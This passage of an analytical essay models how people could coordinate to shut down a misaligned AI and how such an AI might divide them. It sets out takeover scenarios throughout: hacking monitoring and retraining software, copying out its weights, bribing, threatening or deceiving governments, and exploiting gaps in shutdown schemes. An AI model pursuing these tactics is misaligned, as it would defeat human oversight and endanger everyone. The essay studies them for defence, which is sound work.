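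Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, whether or not the movement wins. A member agrees to it only if the value of victory, multiplied by the increase in the chance of victory, is greater than that sacrifice. At *s* = 4, merging two blocs into one raises the chance by about 0.21, so it is worthwhile for a member who values victory at more than about 4.7 times the sacrifice. Members may refuse because they care little about the future, underestimate the harm, or expect to gain from the other side's victory. They may also misjudge the opponent's strength. Someone who believed *s* was 20 would think even a united movement had only about one chance in 2,000, and would probably not bother. Someone who believed *s* was 2 would see no need to merge.

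This part of the model leaves out free riding, the main difficulty that Olson identified. Park and Tegmark assume that any member can veto a merger, so every member is pivotal, meaning that their choice decides the outcome given what the others do, and nobody can free ride. In a movement of ten million people, one person's refusal has no such effect. The assumption suits a few unions or governments negotiating an alliance much better than it suits the public.

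Park and Tegmark support the model with historical examples. In North Africa during the Second World War, a British force of 36,000 defeated 150,000 Italian troops whose positions were too far apart to help one another. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America won protections against AI after a 146-day strike. Park and Tegmark call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak, because they chose cases that fit and did not look for divided movements that won. The writers' strike shows that a fairly large group can win concessions while employers still need its members. But the writers already had a union with rules against working during a strike, which are an example of Olson's selective incentives.

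### Applying the model to a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI might be less divided than the companies Park and Tegmark consider. Their movement can beat an opponent four times as strong (*s* = 4) only because that opponent is split into ten parts. If all the copies of an AI pursued the same aim, *n* might be 1. A united humanity would then have a 0.20 chance of winning at *s* = 4, and a humanity split into two blocs would have a 0.12 chance. Unity would still help, but much less than it does against ten separate opponents. The copies might not cooperate so well, though, and an AI that relied on many companies and workers could lose some of them. Similarly, Park and Tegmark recommend supporting whistleblowers in AI companies because each one weakens the opposing side from within.

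The model also keeps *s* fixed for the whole conflict, but a misaligned AI would probably gain strength as people came to depend on it. A united movement's chance of winning against ten parts falls from 0.80 at *s* = 2 to 0.60 at *s* = 4 and 0.22 at *s* = 8. Park and Tegmark describe a race between companies trying to get people hooked on AI and a public that is slow to organise against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* also implies that delay weakens resistance, since strikes and protests work best while the economy and the state still need people.

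The model also does not distinguish between kinds of strength. Like Esteban and Ray's model, it adds everyone's contributions together, so enough protesters could make up for the absence of a data centre's owner. It is therefore more relevant to halting development, or to a mass refusal to work for an AI, than to switching one off.

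## The case that a small group is what an AI would divide

If only a few governments and companies can shut down a misaligned AI, it has only a few possible opponents. It could identify them from public information and divide them with bribes, threats or deception so that too few act. It would not have to win any of them over completely. Some might delay out of greed or fear, and others might decide that a rival was the real danger.

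The holders are a promising target because many of them already distrust one another. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so the United States and China may reach very different views of who is ahead. They also expect officials to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction until they have some experience of it. A government in that position would worry about its rival while only half believing in the threat from AI.

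### Shulman's account of deals with governments

In a 2023 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman described how an AI could exploit this distrust. In his scenario, AI systems first hack the servers they run on and the software that people use to monitor and retrain them, and nobody notices. If the systems can stay hidden, they hardly need to bargain, because people will go on building the robots and factories that the AI will later control.

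Bargaining matters if misaligned AIs move early, while they still depend on large, identifiable server farms that a government could destroy. Some might not want to wait, since a newer model could replace them or somebody could discover the hack.

Suppose the United States and its allies lead in AI. Shulman imagined the AI copying its weights out and contacting countries on bad terms with the rest of the world, such as North Korea, or other great powers such as China and Russia. The country would supply workers and sites for robots or server farms under the AI's control, in return for technology that let the country catch up. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check, which would help with the problem of trust. Lukas Gloor had made a similar suggestion years earlier in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Rendall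 and colleagues quote. He thought the best governments to approach would be those with little to lose and a lot to gain.

When making the offer, the AI would warn the government that refusing would leave the leading powers ahead or let another country accept and get the technology instead. A government that would refuse if it were sure all the others would too then has a reason to accept, even if it has little trust in the AI, as long as it trusts its rivals less.

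The AI might need only one government to accept. If each of five governments independently had a 10% chance of accepting, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one would. Their fear of one another would probably raise that chance. Having several holders helps when any one of them can end the danger, but it also gives the AI more chances to find a refuge.

Shulman also argued that the more an AI can strengthen its allies, the fewer it needs. He recalled that American forces in the Iraq wars inflicted about 100 times the casualties they suffered in direct clashes, largely because their weapons were smarter and better aimed. An ally with an AI's help might soon be too dangerous for anyone else to attack.

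Former OpenAI employees say that the company once considered a sales pitch of this kind. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, which retells an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Greg Brockman suggested in 2017 that OpenAI could play powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for its technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best move leaves all of them worse off. He said every nation would need to pay, which made not paying "kind of dangerous". OpenAI denied this account and called it "ridiculous", as PC Gamer reported in *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Nobody learned whether governments would have bid, because the company dropped the idea after some employees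 threatened to quit, a constraint that a misaligned AI would not face.

Patel found it hard to believe that even China or Russia would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, although he accepted that the AI could pretend to be a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never chosen the officials it was supposed to obey, that it had nothing against humanity, and that it would treat its helpers well afterwards. That promise would not be absurd, because treating them well would take few of its resources. The AI could also make threats, and Shulman expected it to negotiate better than the best human politicians, using stolen information about the other side.

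Patel's objection is convincing if the government knows it is dealing with an AI that wants to take over. It is weaker if the AI hides behind people, or if a rival seems about to sign. Shulman's story also assumes that all the world's AI systems have already turned against their operators. If some were still trustworthy, governments could use them to check what their rivals were doing.

Most of the measures Shulman thought would stop the process have to come before the first offer. He had no faith in a late uprising, because an AI that controlled territory could watch everyone through their phones. Chip production is concentrated in a few places, which gives governments a chance to regulate the most dangerous development worldwide while they still have control. If slowing down could avert a 10% risk of catastrophe, he thought it clearly worth spending one, two or three years on the most dangerous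 stage instead of a few months.

Shulman put particular hope in shared evidence. If an experiment caught an AI planning a takeover, each government would take the danger more seriously and would know that its rivals had seen the same result, so it could expect more cooperation from them. He worried that this effect would fade as safety improved, since people tend to treat a risk of 1% or 0.1% as zero. Repeated dealings and mutual inspection would help with that. His own estimate of the chance of a forcible AI takeover was one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

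### Payment, threats, deception and promises

Shulman's AI uses several means at once, and they work differently. The member who pays 10 (*C*) for a good worth 12 (*V*) passes Olson's test but gains only 2, so the AI could stop that member by offering 3 for doing nothing.

A bribe would work like that offer. An AI might give a country that has fallen behind a better chip design in exchange for leaving one data centre alone. This could tempt a government that thinks the danger is small, but a government convinced that everyone will die would have little reason to accept.

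A threat raises *C*. Shulman suggested that an AI with enough stolen information could threaten to have a national leader killed that same day. The country might still gain enormously from a shutdown, but the frightened leader may be the only person who can order it.

A holder deceived about who is to blame may be as willing to act as before, but against the wrong target. In Joshua Clymer's fictional scenario *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers. Clymer calls the story his "worst nightmare" and says it is not a prediction. A government deceived in this way has no offer to refuse, because it doesn't know an AI is involved.

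Promises to spare certain people lower *V*, since stopping a takeover is worth less to anyone who expects to survive it comfortably. An AI might tell a small country that its people will be safe if it stays neutral. If that promise cut the value of a shutdown to the country from 12 to 6, a shutdown that cost it 10 would no longer be worthwhile. Shulman thought such a promise might be true, though it would be hard for anyone to know. Whether an AI could make it credible is a separate and difficult question.

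### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Shulman compared all this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, an analogy he took from Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo had set it out in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), which argues that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

By Kokotajlo's count, Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire had about 6 million inhabitants, according to Lakeman (2025) in *Conquest of the Incas*. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, two years later, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up little more than 1% of the army at most. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, in the middle of a civil war. He took the emperor hostage, later killed him,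 and captured the capital in alliance with some of the Inca generals. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had the help of local allies, but his enemies had more cannons in several battles.

Kokotajlo credited these men with somewhat better technology and with diplomatic skill gained from experience. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover a "diplomatic process" in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An AI might similarly begin by advising one side in a human conflict and end up ruling both. The invaders weren't united, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo was astonished that no local ruler managed to play the Spaniards against one another.

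One episode from the Aztec war comes close to what Shulman described. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, in *Diaz del Castillo Reports on Usefulness of Dona Marina*, recalled the panic when the tax collectors of Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, reached a town whose chiefs were hosting the Spaniards. The chiefs didn't know which side to support. Cortés persuaded them to arrest the collectors, then secretly freed two and sent them home with friendly messages. The chiefs, now rebels, needed Spanish protection, and the emperor, thinking Cortés had done him a favour, sent a friendly embassy.

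Historians object that stories like this give the Spaniards too much credit. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo accepts that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies but stresses that they had their own aims. The most important allies were the people of Tlaxcala, who had held off the Aztecs for decades and saw a chance to overturn the order that threatened them. A victorious power in that region normally collected taxes and left local politics alone, so Spain's allies did not expect the direct rule that followed.

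The historian Matthew Restall goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. According to Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's review, Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently left their alliance to side with the Aztecs. On this account, the final siege was a war among local noble factions, and Cortés was mediocre before and after it.

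If Restall is right, Cortés is poor evidence that a cunning outsider can divide a united people, because the local powers were already divided and some of them were using him. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection and argued that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, their success makes an AI takeover look easier. This is partly persuasive, because today's great powers are hardly united either. But on Restall's account the outcome depended more on old local hatreds than on the invader's skill, and an AI could not count on finding the same hatreds among the holders it needed to divide.

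Other readers thought disease explained the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and fled the capital, that it killed his allies too, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. The timing supports him on Cortés's early alliances. The Afonso example is weaker, since Afonso captured ports and did not try to conquer whole empires.

Kokotajlo also chose campaigns that succeeded, and he found Afonso by looking for a third case like the first two. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he said that perhaps a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that some attempts to conquer India had probably failed. Three successes don't show how often a small force wins, and he described them as suggestive, not as proof.

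A government considering an AI's offer can read about the allies' later history before it chooses, and could take that history as a warning or an inducement. The Spaniards broke their treaties and came to dominate the region. Yet Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century, and so did better out of the war than the Aztecs.

### Bribing the few or outwaiting the many

Defenders of this view have to show that an AI would find it easier to bribe, frighten or deceive a few holders than to win over or outwait a large number of people. Showing that these tactics could work on five governments is not enough, because an AI could try them on any opponent.

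Dividing a small group is probably easier for an AI than winning over the public. It could study a few leaders closely and make each of them a private offer, while a campaign to persuade millions would be hard to hide. Shulman doubted that propaganda would be decisive, because people resist persuasion.

An AI may be able to outwait a large group without dividing it. If every worker leaves resistance to the others, as Olson would predict, the AI gets what it wants without paying anyone. It may only have to avoid provoking people while they come to depend on it. A few holders, by contrast, can compare the offers they receive, and each knows that its own refusal might decide the outcome. Models of offers that depend on what the other holders do are therefore important to this view, as are cases such as the Chinese state of Qin, which defeated its rivals one by one.

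Approaching a holder also carries a risk for the AI that waiting does not. A government that refused an offer could publish it, which would give the others the kind of shared evidence Shulman hoped for. The AI would then have to rely on the others' distrust, since some might suspect the government of forging the offer to frighten them into switching off their own systems.

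## How many holders must act for a shutdown to work

Knowing how many holders must act to shut down a misaligned AI is more useful than knowing how many holders there are. If any one of five could do it, the AI would have to win over all five to prevent a shutdown, but if all five had to act, it would have to win over only one.

### How contributions combine

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up, so that ten people giving one unit each produce as much as one person giving ten. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other possibilities. Under a "weakest-link" rule, a group gets only as much as its least generous member provides. If each farmer on a low island maintains the sea wall in front of their own land, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others have built. Under a "best-shot" rule, the group gets as much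 as its most generous member provides. If several gun crews fire at one incoming missile, a single hit protects everybody.

In symbols, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gave the weakest-link rule as

*X* = min *xᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is what member *i* contributes and *X* is what the whole group receives. The best-shot rule has a maximum in place of the minimum.

Each holder either shuts its machines down or leaves them on, so its contribution is 1 or 0. The best-shot rule describes an any-one shutdown, in which a single holder can stop the AI. The weakest-link rule describes an every-one shutdown, in which the AI survives if any holder fails to act. A threshold shutdown falls between the two and requires a set number of holders to act, such as three out of five.

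Suppose each holder has a 0.9 chance of acting when the danger is real, and that no holder's decision affects another's. If any one of five is enough, the shutdown fails only when all five fail to act, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If three of the five must act, the shutdown works about 99% of the time. If all five must act, the chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and if there are twelve holders and all must act, it falls to 28%. For a 90% chance that all twelve act, each would have to be about 99.1% reliable.

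Free riding works in the opposite direction. When any one holder can end the danger (the best-shot rule), each can hope that another will act instead. When all of them must act (the weakest-link rule), a holder that expects the others to act knows that staying out would lose the benefit for everyone, itself included. Hirshleifer concluded that groups underprovide public goods most under the best-shot rule and much less under the weakest-link rule. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival can depend on each person doing their part. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports strong support for the predicted difference between the two rules, from experiments in which people chose one after another.

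Holders may therefore be less likely to act when any one of them is enough than when all of them are needed. But they would have to be far less likely to act before the shutdown became less likely to succeed. If one was enough, five holders who each acted only 16% of the time would succeed about as often as five who each acted 90% of the time when all were needed.

### When holders' decisions are linked

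Real holders would read much of the same intelligence and watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. In the extreme case, all five act 90% of the time and none act the other 10%, so the chance of success is 0.9 whether the shutdown needs one of them or all five. The table compares this with independent decisions and with a mixed case, in which the holders move together half the time and decide separately the other half.

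| Holders who must act | Independent decisions | Linked half the time | Always linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.99999 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Three of five | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| All twelve | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

If the holders always make the same choice, a shutdown that any one of them could carry out is ten thousand times more likely to fail, but one that needs all of them is much more likely to succeed. A false reassurance that reached every holder at once would therefore do the most harm where one holder would have been enough, while a treaty or joint order would do the most good where all of them have to act.

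Rivalry can link decisions in a more damaging way. Suppose that each time a shutdown is needed, four of five companies agree to stop and the fifth keeps its AI running to take their customers. If each company is the holdout equally often, each stops in 80% of cases, but a shutdown that needs all five never happens.

### How many the AI needs

Suppose five companies each run copies of a misaligned AI in their own data centres, and none of them can reach the others' machines. If any one company refuses to shut its copies down, the AI survives, so all five have to act. A company that closed its data centres alone would bear the full cost and still face the AI on the other four companies' machines. None of them has Olson's reason to act alone, however highly it values survival, so the five are not a privileged group, and Hardin's *k* would be 5.

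The general rule is simple. If there are *n* holders and the AI needs *m* of them to keep going, then

*n* − *m* + 1

of them must act to stop it. An AI that can live on one company's machines can survive four refusals to serve it, so stopping it takes all five. An AI that needs three of the five fails once three have shut down. If it needs all five, any one of them can stop it.

The firms that make AI chips are closer to this last case. Each firm depends on the one before it in the supply chain, so a single refusal could be enough. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, think a single state might be able to impose a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips as a last resort.

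Refusing to work for an AI is nearly an every-one case, on a far larger scale, because the AI needs some helpers but no particular ones. If a million people had the right skills and the AI needed a thousand of them, 999,001 would have to refuse. Even a boycott that persuaded 99% of them would leave 10,000 willing people, ten times as many as the AI needed. Fewer people would have to refuse where skills are scarce. If only 50 engineers could maintain some essential machine and the AI needed 40 of them, eleven refusals would be enough.

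The rule treats an AI as either running or stopped. But an AI that lost four-fifths of its machines would run fewer copies and do everything more slowly, so a shutdown by four of five companies would still help, and might leave enough time to deal with the fifth. How much it helped would depend on how much computing power the fifth company had.

### Who owns the computing power

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. About 24% belonged to everyone else, including xAI and smaller cloud companies such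 as CoreWeave.

The small shares matter as much to a shutdown as the large ones, although ownership looks concentrated and five companies could certainly hinder an AI. Epoch AI puts the total AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, so the Chinese companies' 5% is about a million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million in December 2025 for all its research, training and products, and that a company with a million could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. If every owner outside China shut down, a misaligned AI that had reached the Chinese machines would lose 95% of the world's AI computing power and still have nearly as much as Anthropic had.

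These shares describe the end of 2025, and the total has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's shipments. That one quarter's shipments equal a tenth of all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025. As the total grows, an owner with a fixed share of it can shelter a larger AI.

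An AI that needed a great deal of computing power would be easier to stop. Suppose it became harmless once 60% of the world's AI chips were off. The five largest owners could together switch off that many, but Google would have a veto among them because the other four own only 46% in total. This is a threshold shutdown in which the holders' decisions carry very different weights.

The companies that develop the most capable models mostly rent their machines. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic uses mainly Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that Anthropic signed up CoreWeave in April 2026 and agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI. While a model still obeys its developer, the developer can stop it on all these machines at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If the developer lost control, each owner would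 have to shut the model down on its own machines, so each new supplier adds another owner who would have to act.

An AI that broke out would also have plenty of computers to move to. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

Governments can reduce the number of decisions a shutdown requires. The five largest owners are all American, so a single US government order could shut down 71% of the world's AI computing power if the companies obeyed it everywhere. The shutdown would then depend on governments and the few companies outside their reach. At least the American and Chinese governments would have to act, and probably other holders, because American companies often build data centres abroad and smaller owners are scattered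 across many countries.

A government can also close a site on its own territory if the owner won't. If the owner and the local government each had an independent 0.9 chance of acting, and either could close the site, the chance of closing it would be 0.99. The chance that five such sites would all close would be about 95%, compared with 59% if only the owners could act. This backup works well for a handful of sites, but with a thousand, the chance that all would close is about one in 23,000.

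### Power suppliers and the internet's operators

A power company can usually force a data centre onto its backup generators, but a shutdown also needs someone to stop the generators' fuel. Some utilities already have the right to interrupt large computing customers. Hydro-Québec, for example, can tell cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that shutting down a data centre this way means cutting off its backup supply as well as its main one. The backup generators usually belong to the data centre, and some sites now generate all their own power.

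A power cut also stops everything else in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computing, so that officials could shut them down without stopping the other computing. Even then, each utility serves only its own area. An AI with copies in twenty regions would survive if one of them kept its power, so every utility supplying those copies would have to act, much like the data centres' owners.

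Cutting off the internet would leave the machines running but might stop an AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation examined what the United States could do alone, and quickly, against an AI that had already spread around the world. He counted the organisations behind the internet's main systems. Twelve organisations operate the root servers at the top of the system that turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Five regional registries manage those addresses. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 points, and companies had laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables by early 2025.

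The chance that all twelve root-server operators would act depends heavily on who can give them orders. If each decided independently, the chance would be the 0.28 calculated earlier. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If one American order bound all nine, only four decisions would remain, and the chance would rise to 0.66. If the three allied governments had also agreed in advance to follow the American decision, it would rise to 0.9.

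Even disabling every root server might not help much. Vermeer thought the root servers an easier target than the internet's other systems, but a capable AI could probably manage without domain names, which exist for people's convenience. He judged that physically disconnecting the internet would need near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Any of these measures would hinder the AI without removing it, and people would have to organise the rest of the work without the internet.

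Vermeer also considered nuclear explosions in space, which could disable electronics over a wide area. He found their effect on data centres very uncertain, and other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of an attack. He thought specialised AI tools that hunt down the rogue system were relatively more promising but highly speculative. He concluded that options the United States could use alone were unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan a joint response before any crisis, and that preventing the situation was the priority. Because he examined only unilateral options with global reach, his study is good evidence that one government could not stop a widely spread AI, but much weaker evidence about what several governments could do with a plan. He also left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thought would often be better where officials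 knew which machines to target.

### Models that anyone can copy

Knowing which machines to target may be the hardest part of a shutdown. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. If the AI has spread to personal computers, they think a shutdown may not be possible, and that finding every copy could be "effectively impossible".

Developers who publish their models' weights allow this kind of spread from the start. The UK's AI Security Institute says that releasing a dangerous model's weights creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. If ten thousand users were running their own copies, all of them would have to shut theirs down to stop the model.

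Models with published weights are also not far behind the best private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the most capable of them have trailed the leading private models by an average of four months. In cyber capabilities the gap was six to seven months. It also reports that one of these models, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

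So an ability that one company can withdraw today may be impossible for anyone to withdraw by next summer. The gap between open and private models is only a gap in ability, though, and an open model that matches a private one in ability need not share its aims. The largest open models also need far more chips than a home computer has, so most of their copies probably run in data centres, where somebody could in principle find them. A shutdown that needs only one holder to act is most realistic in the months before a dangerous model's weights leak or a rival publishes something similar.

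### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build the off-switch into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called offline licensing. Each chip is licensed for a set number of calculations, after which it stops or slows down severely until its owner gets a new licence from a regulator or treaty organisation. The licence is a coded message that the chip can check and that nobody without the issuer's secret key should be able to forge. It can arrive on a storage device, so the system works even for machines with no internet connection. In a scheme that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes to RAND, chips without a valid licence would run at 1% of their normal performance. Intel already uses a similar technique to sell processors with features that customers can activate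 later.

A licence is safer than a remote "stop" command because whoever controls a chip can block incoming messages. An AI that had taken over a data centre could ignore an order to stop, but it could not forge a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls withholding a licence the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

Licences also reverse the effect of free riding. It normally protects the AI, because a data centre keeps running if the company that owns it does nothing. With licences, the chips would stop unless the licensing authority acted, so free riding would work against the AI.

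The designers choose how many authorities must act. Suppose five governments hold keys. If a chip needs approval from all five to run, any one of them can stop it by withholding approval. If it needs approval from three, three must withhold it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also allows a chip to run with a licence from any one of a set of governments, so stopping it would require all of them to refuse. That rule would reassure a country afraid that a rival could veto the use of its computers, but it would make the switch nearly useless against an AI that had won over one government.

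*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, mainly so that a thief who stole one key could not approve chips without limit. This rule also makes it easier to stop the chips, since fewer parties have to withhold approval, but it creates new ways to stop them by accident. If someone destroyed all the keys, every chip would stop permanently, so the paper recommends keeping backups in several places. It also recommends licences that last for days, in case the network fails. A misaligned AI could then keep running for days after the authorities decided to stop it.

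None of this exists on the necessary scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes off-switches built into hardware as largely theoretical, and notes that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version using firmware, the basic software stored on a chip, could be ready within a year and work on existing chips, but a well-resourced opponent, such as a misaligned AI skilled at hacking, might tamper with it.

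Every country with advanced chips would also have to take part. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed such licences in 2024, recognised that countries would need to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips. If one country kept making chips without it, an AI could move there. Licensing therefore still requires everyone to cooperate, but in the years before a crisis, when governments have more time to agree and less reason to hurry.

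### Needless shutdowns

The fewer holders a shutdown needs, the more easily it can happen by mistake. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 2% chance of wrongly acting in a false alarm. If one holder is enough, a false alarm causes a needless shutdown 9.6% of the time, because the chance that all five hold back is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. With one false alarm a year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in ten years would be about 64%.

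This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group in which each member can take some step that affects everyone. They show that even if every member cares only about the common good, the step happens more often than it should when each follows their own judgement, because the member who most overestimates the benefit is the one who acts. They propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases.

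Requiring a second or third holder to agree greatly reduces the problem, at least when their mistakes are independent. This table uses the same five holders, each with a 0.9 chance of acting in a real emergency and a 0.02 chance of acting in a false alarm.

| Holders who must act | Shutdown works in a real emergency | Needless shutdown in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | about 1 in 10 |
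| 2 | 99.95% | about 1 in 260 |
| 3 | 99.1% | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 91.9% | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5 | 59.0% | about 1 in 300 million |

Whether a shutdown should require two holders or one depends on how much worse a takeover would be than a mistaken shutdown. If one alarm in ten were real, the single-holder rule would be better only if a missed takeover were more than about 1,800 times as bad as a needless shutdown. Counting only lives, human extinction would be that much worse than any shutdown that killed fewer than about 4 million people. So even with these figures there is a case for letting one holder decide, provided that society could survive the occasional mistake. That case would be weaker if people relied on AI to run hospitals and power grids.

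Requiring three of the five governments to sign would do very little to prevent a mistaken shutdown if they tend to make the same mistakes. A forged report that fooled one might well fool all five. Holders who want protection from false alarms need separate sources of evidence as well as separate keys.

The reasoning of Bostrom and colleagues, usually read as a warning against rash action, also applies to leaving a suspect AI switched on. If all five companies must act to shut it down, the one most confident that the AI is harmless decides for everyone, even when the other four have good reason to be afraid. Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, that company should give way. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, which defends acting alone, points out that they conceded that the historical record does not clearly support this principle. People who broke with the consensus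 have often been right, though few had the power to shut down an economy.

How long a shutdown lasts matters as much as who can start it. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause an activity when a monitoring system raises an alert, unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing one company's AI agents for an afternoon does little harm, so OpenAI can tolerate mistaken pauses. Governments could do something similar on a larger scale by letting any one of five holders impose a pause of a day or two but requiring three to extend it. On the figures above, a false alarm would still cause a needless pause about one time in ten. If the holders used the pause to check the evidence separately, it would lead to a needless long shutdown only about once in 13,000 times.

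## Whether one holder would act alone

If any one of five holders can stop a misaligned AI, and each independently has a 0.9 chance of acting, the AI survives one emergency in 100,000. That figure assumes no holder is counting on the others. But a shutdown is expensive for whoever orders it, so a holder that expects a rival to order one has a good reason to wait.

Olson's test establishes only whether a member would act if nobody else were going to, so five holders could all pass it and still each wait for another to act.

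### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation as a game. One volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but only volunteers make a sacrifice. Volunteering is a waste if somebody else does it, but everyone loses if nobody does. Diekmann connected the game with "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders in an emergency to leave helping to one another, which the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

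Suppose there are *N* holders. Stopping the AI is worth *b* to each of them and costs *c* to whoever does it, with *c* less than *b*. Let *p* be the chance that any given holder acts. A holder that acts ends up with *b* − *c*. A holder that waits gets *b*, unless all the other *N* − 1 holders wait too, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). If waiting paid better, holders would act less often, and if acting paid better, they would act more often. The game is therefore in balance when the two pay the same, which happens when

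*c* = *b*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

Solving this for 1 − *p*, the chance that one holder waits, gives (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The chance that all *N* of them wait is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

Suppose the burden of acting is a tenth of its benefit. With two holders, the exponent is 2 and the chance that nobody acts is 0.1², or 1%. With five, the exponent is 1.25 and the chance is 5.6%, more than five thousand times as high as it would be if the five ignored one another. As the number of holders grows, the exponent falls towards 1 and the chance that nobody acts rises towards 10%. A single holder would always act, having nobody else to rely on.

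These figures are for holders who are certain of the danger. If each holder is only 20% sure that the AI is dangerous, a shutdown is worth a fifth as much to that holder, and *c*/*b* rises from 0.1 to 0.5. With five holders, the chance that nobody acts against a real danger is then 42%. The table gives this chance for different numbers of holders and degrees of confidence.

| How sure each holder is of the danger | One holder | Two holders | Five holders | Twelve holders |
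|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0% | 1% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| 20% | 0% | 25% | 42% | 47% |
| Under 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When five holders are each 20% sure, each acts only 16% of the time. But their waiting makes needless shutdowns less common.

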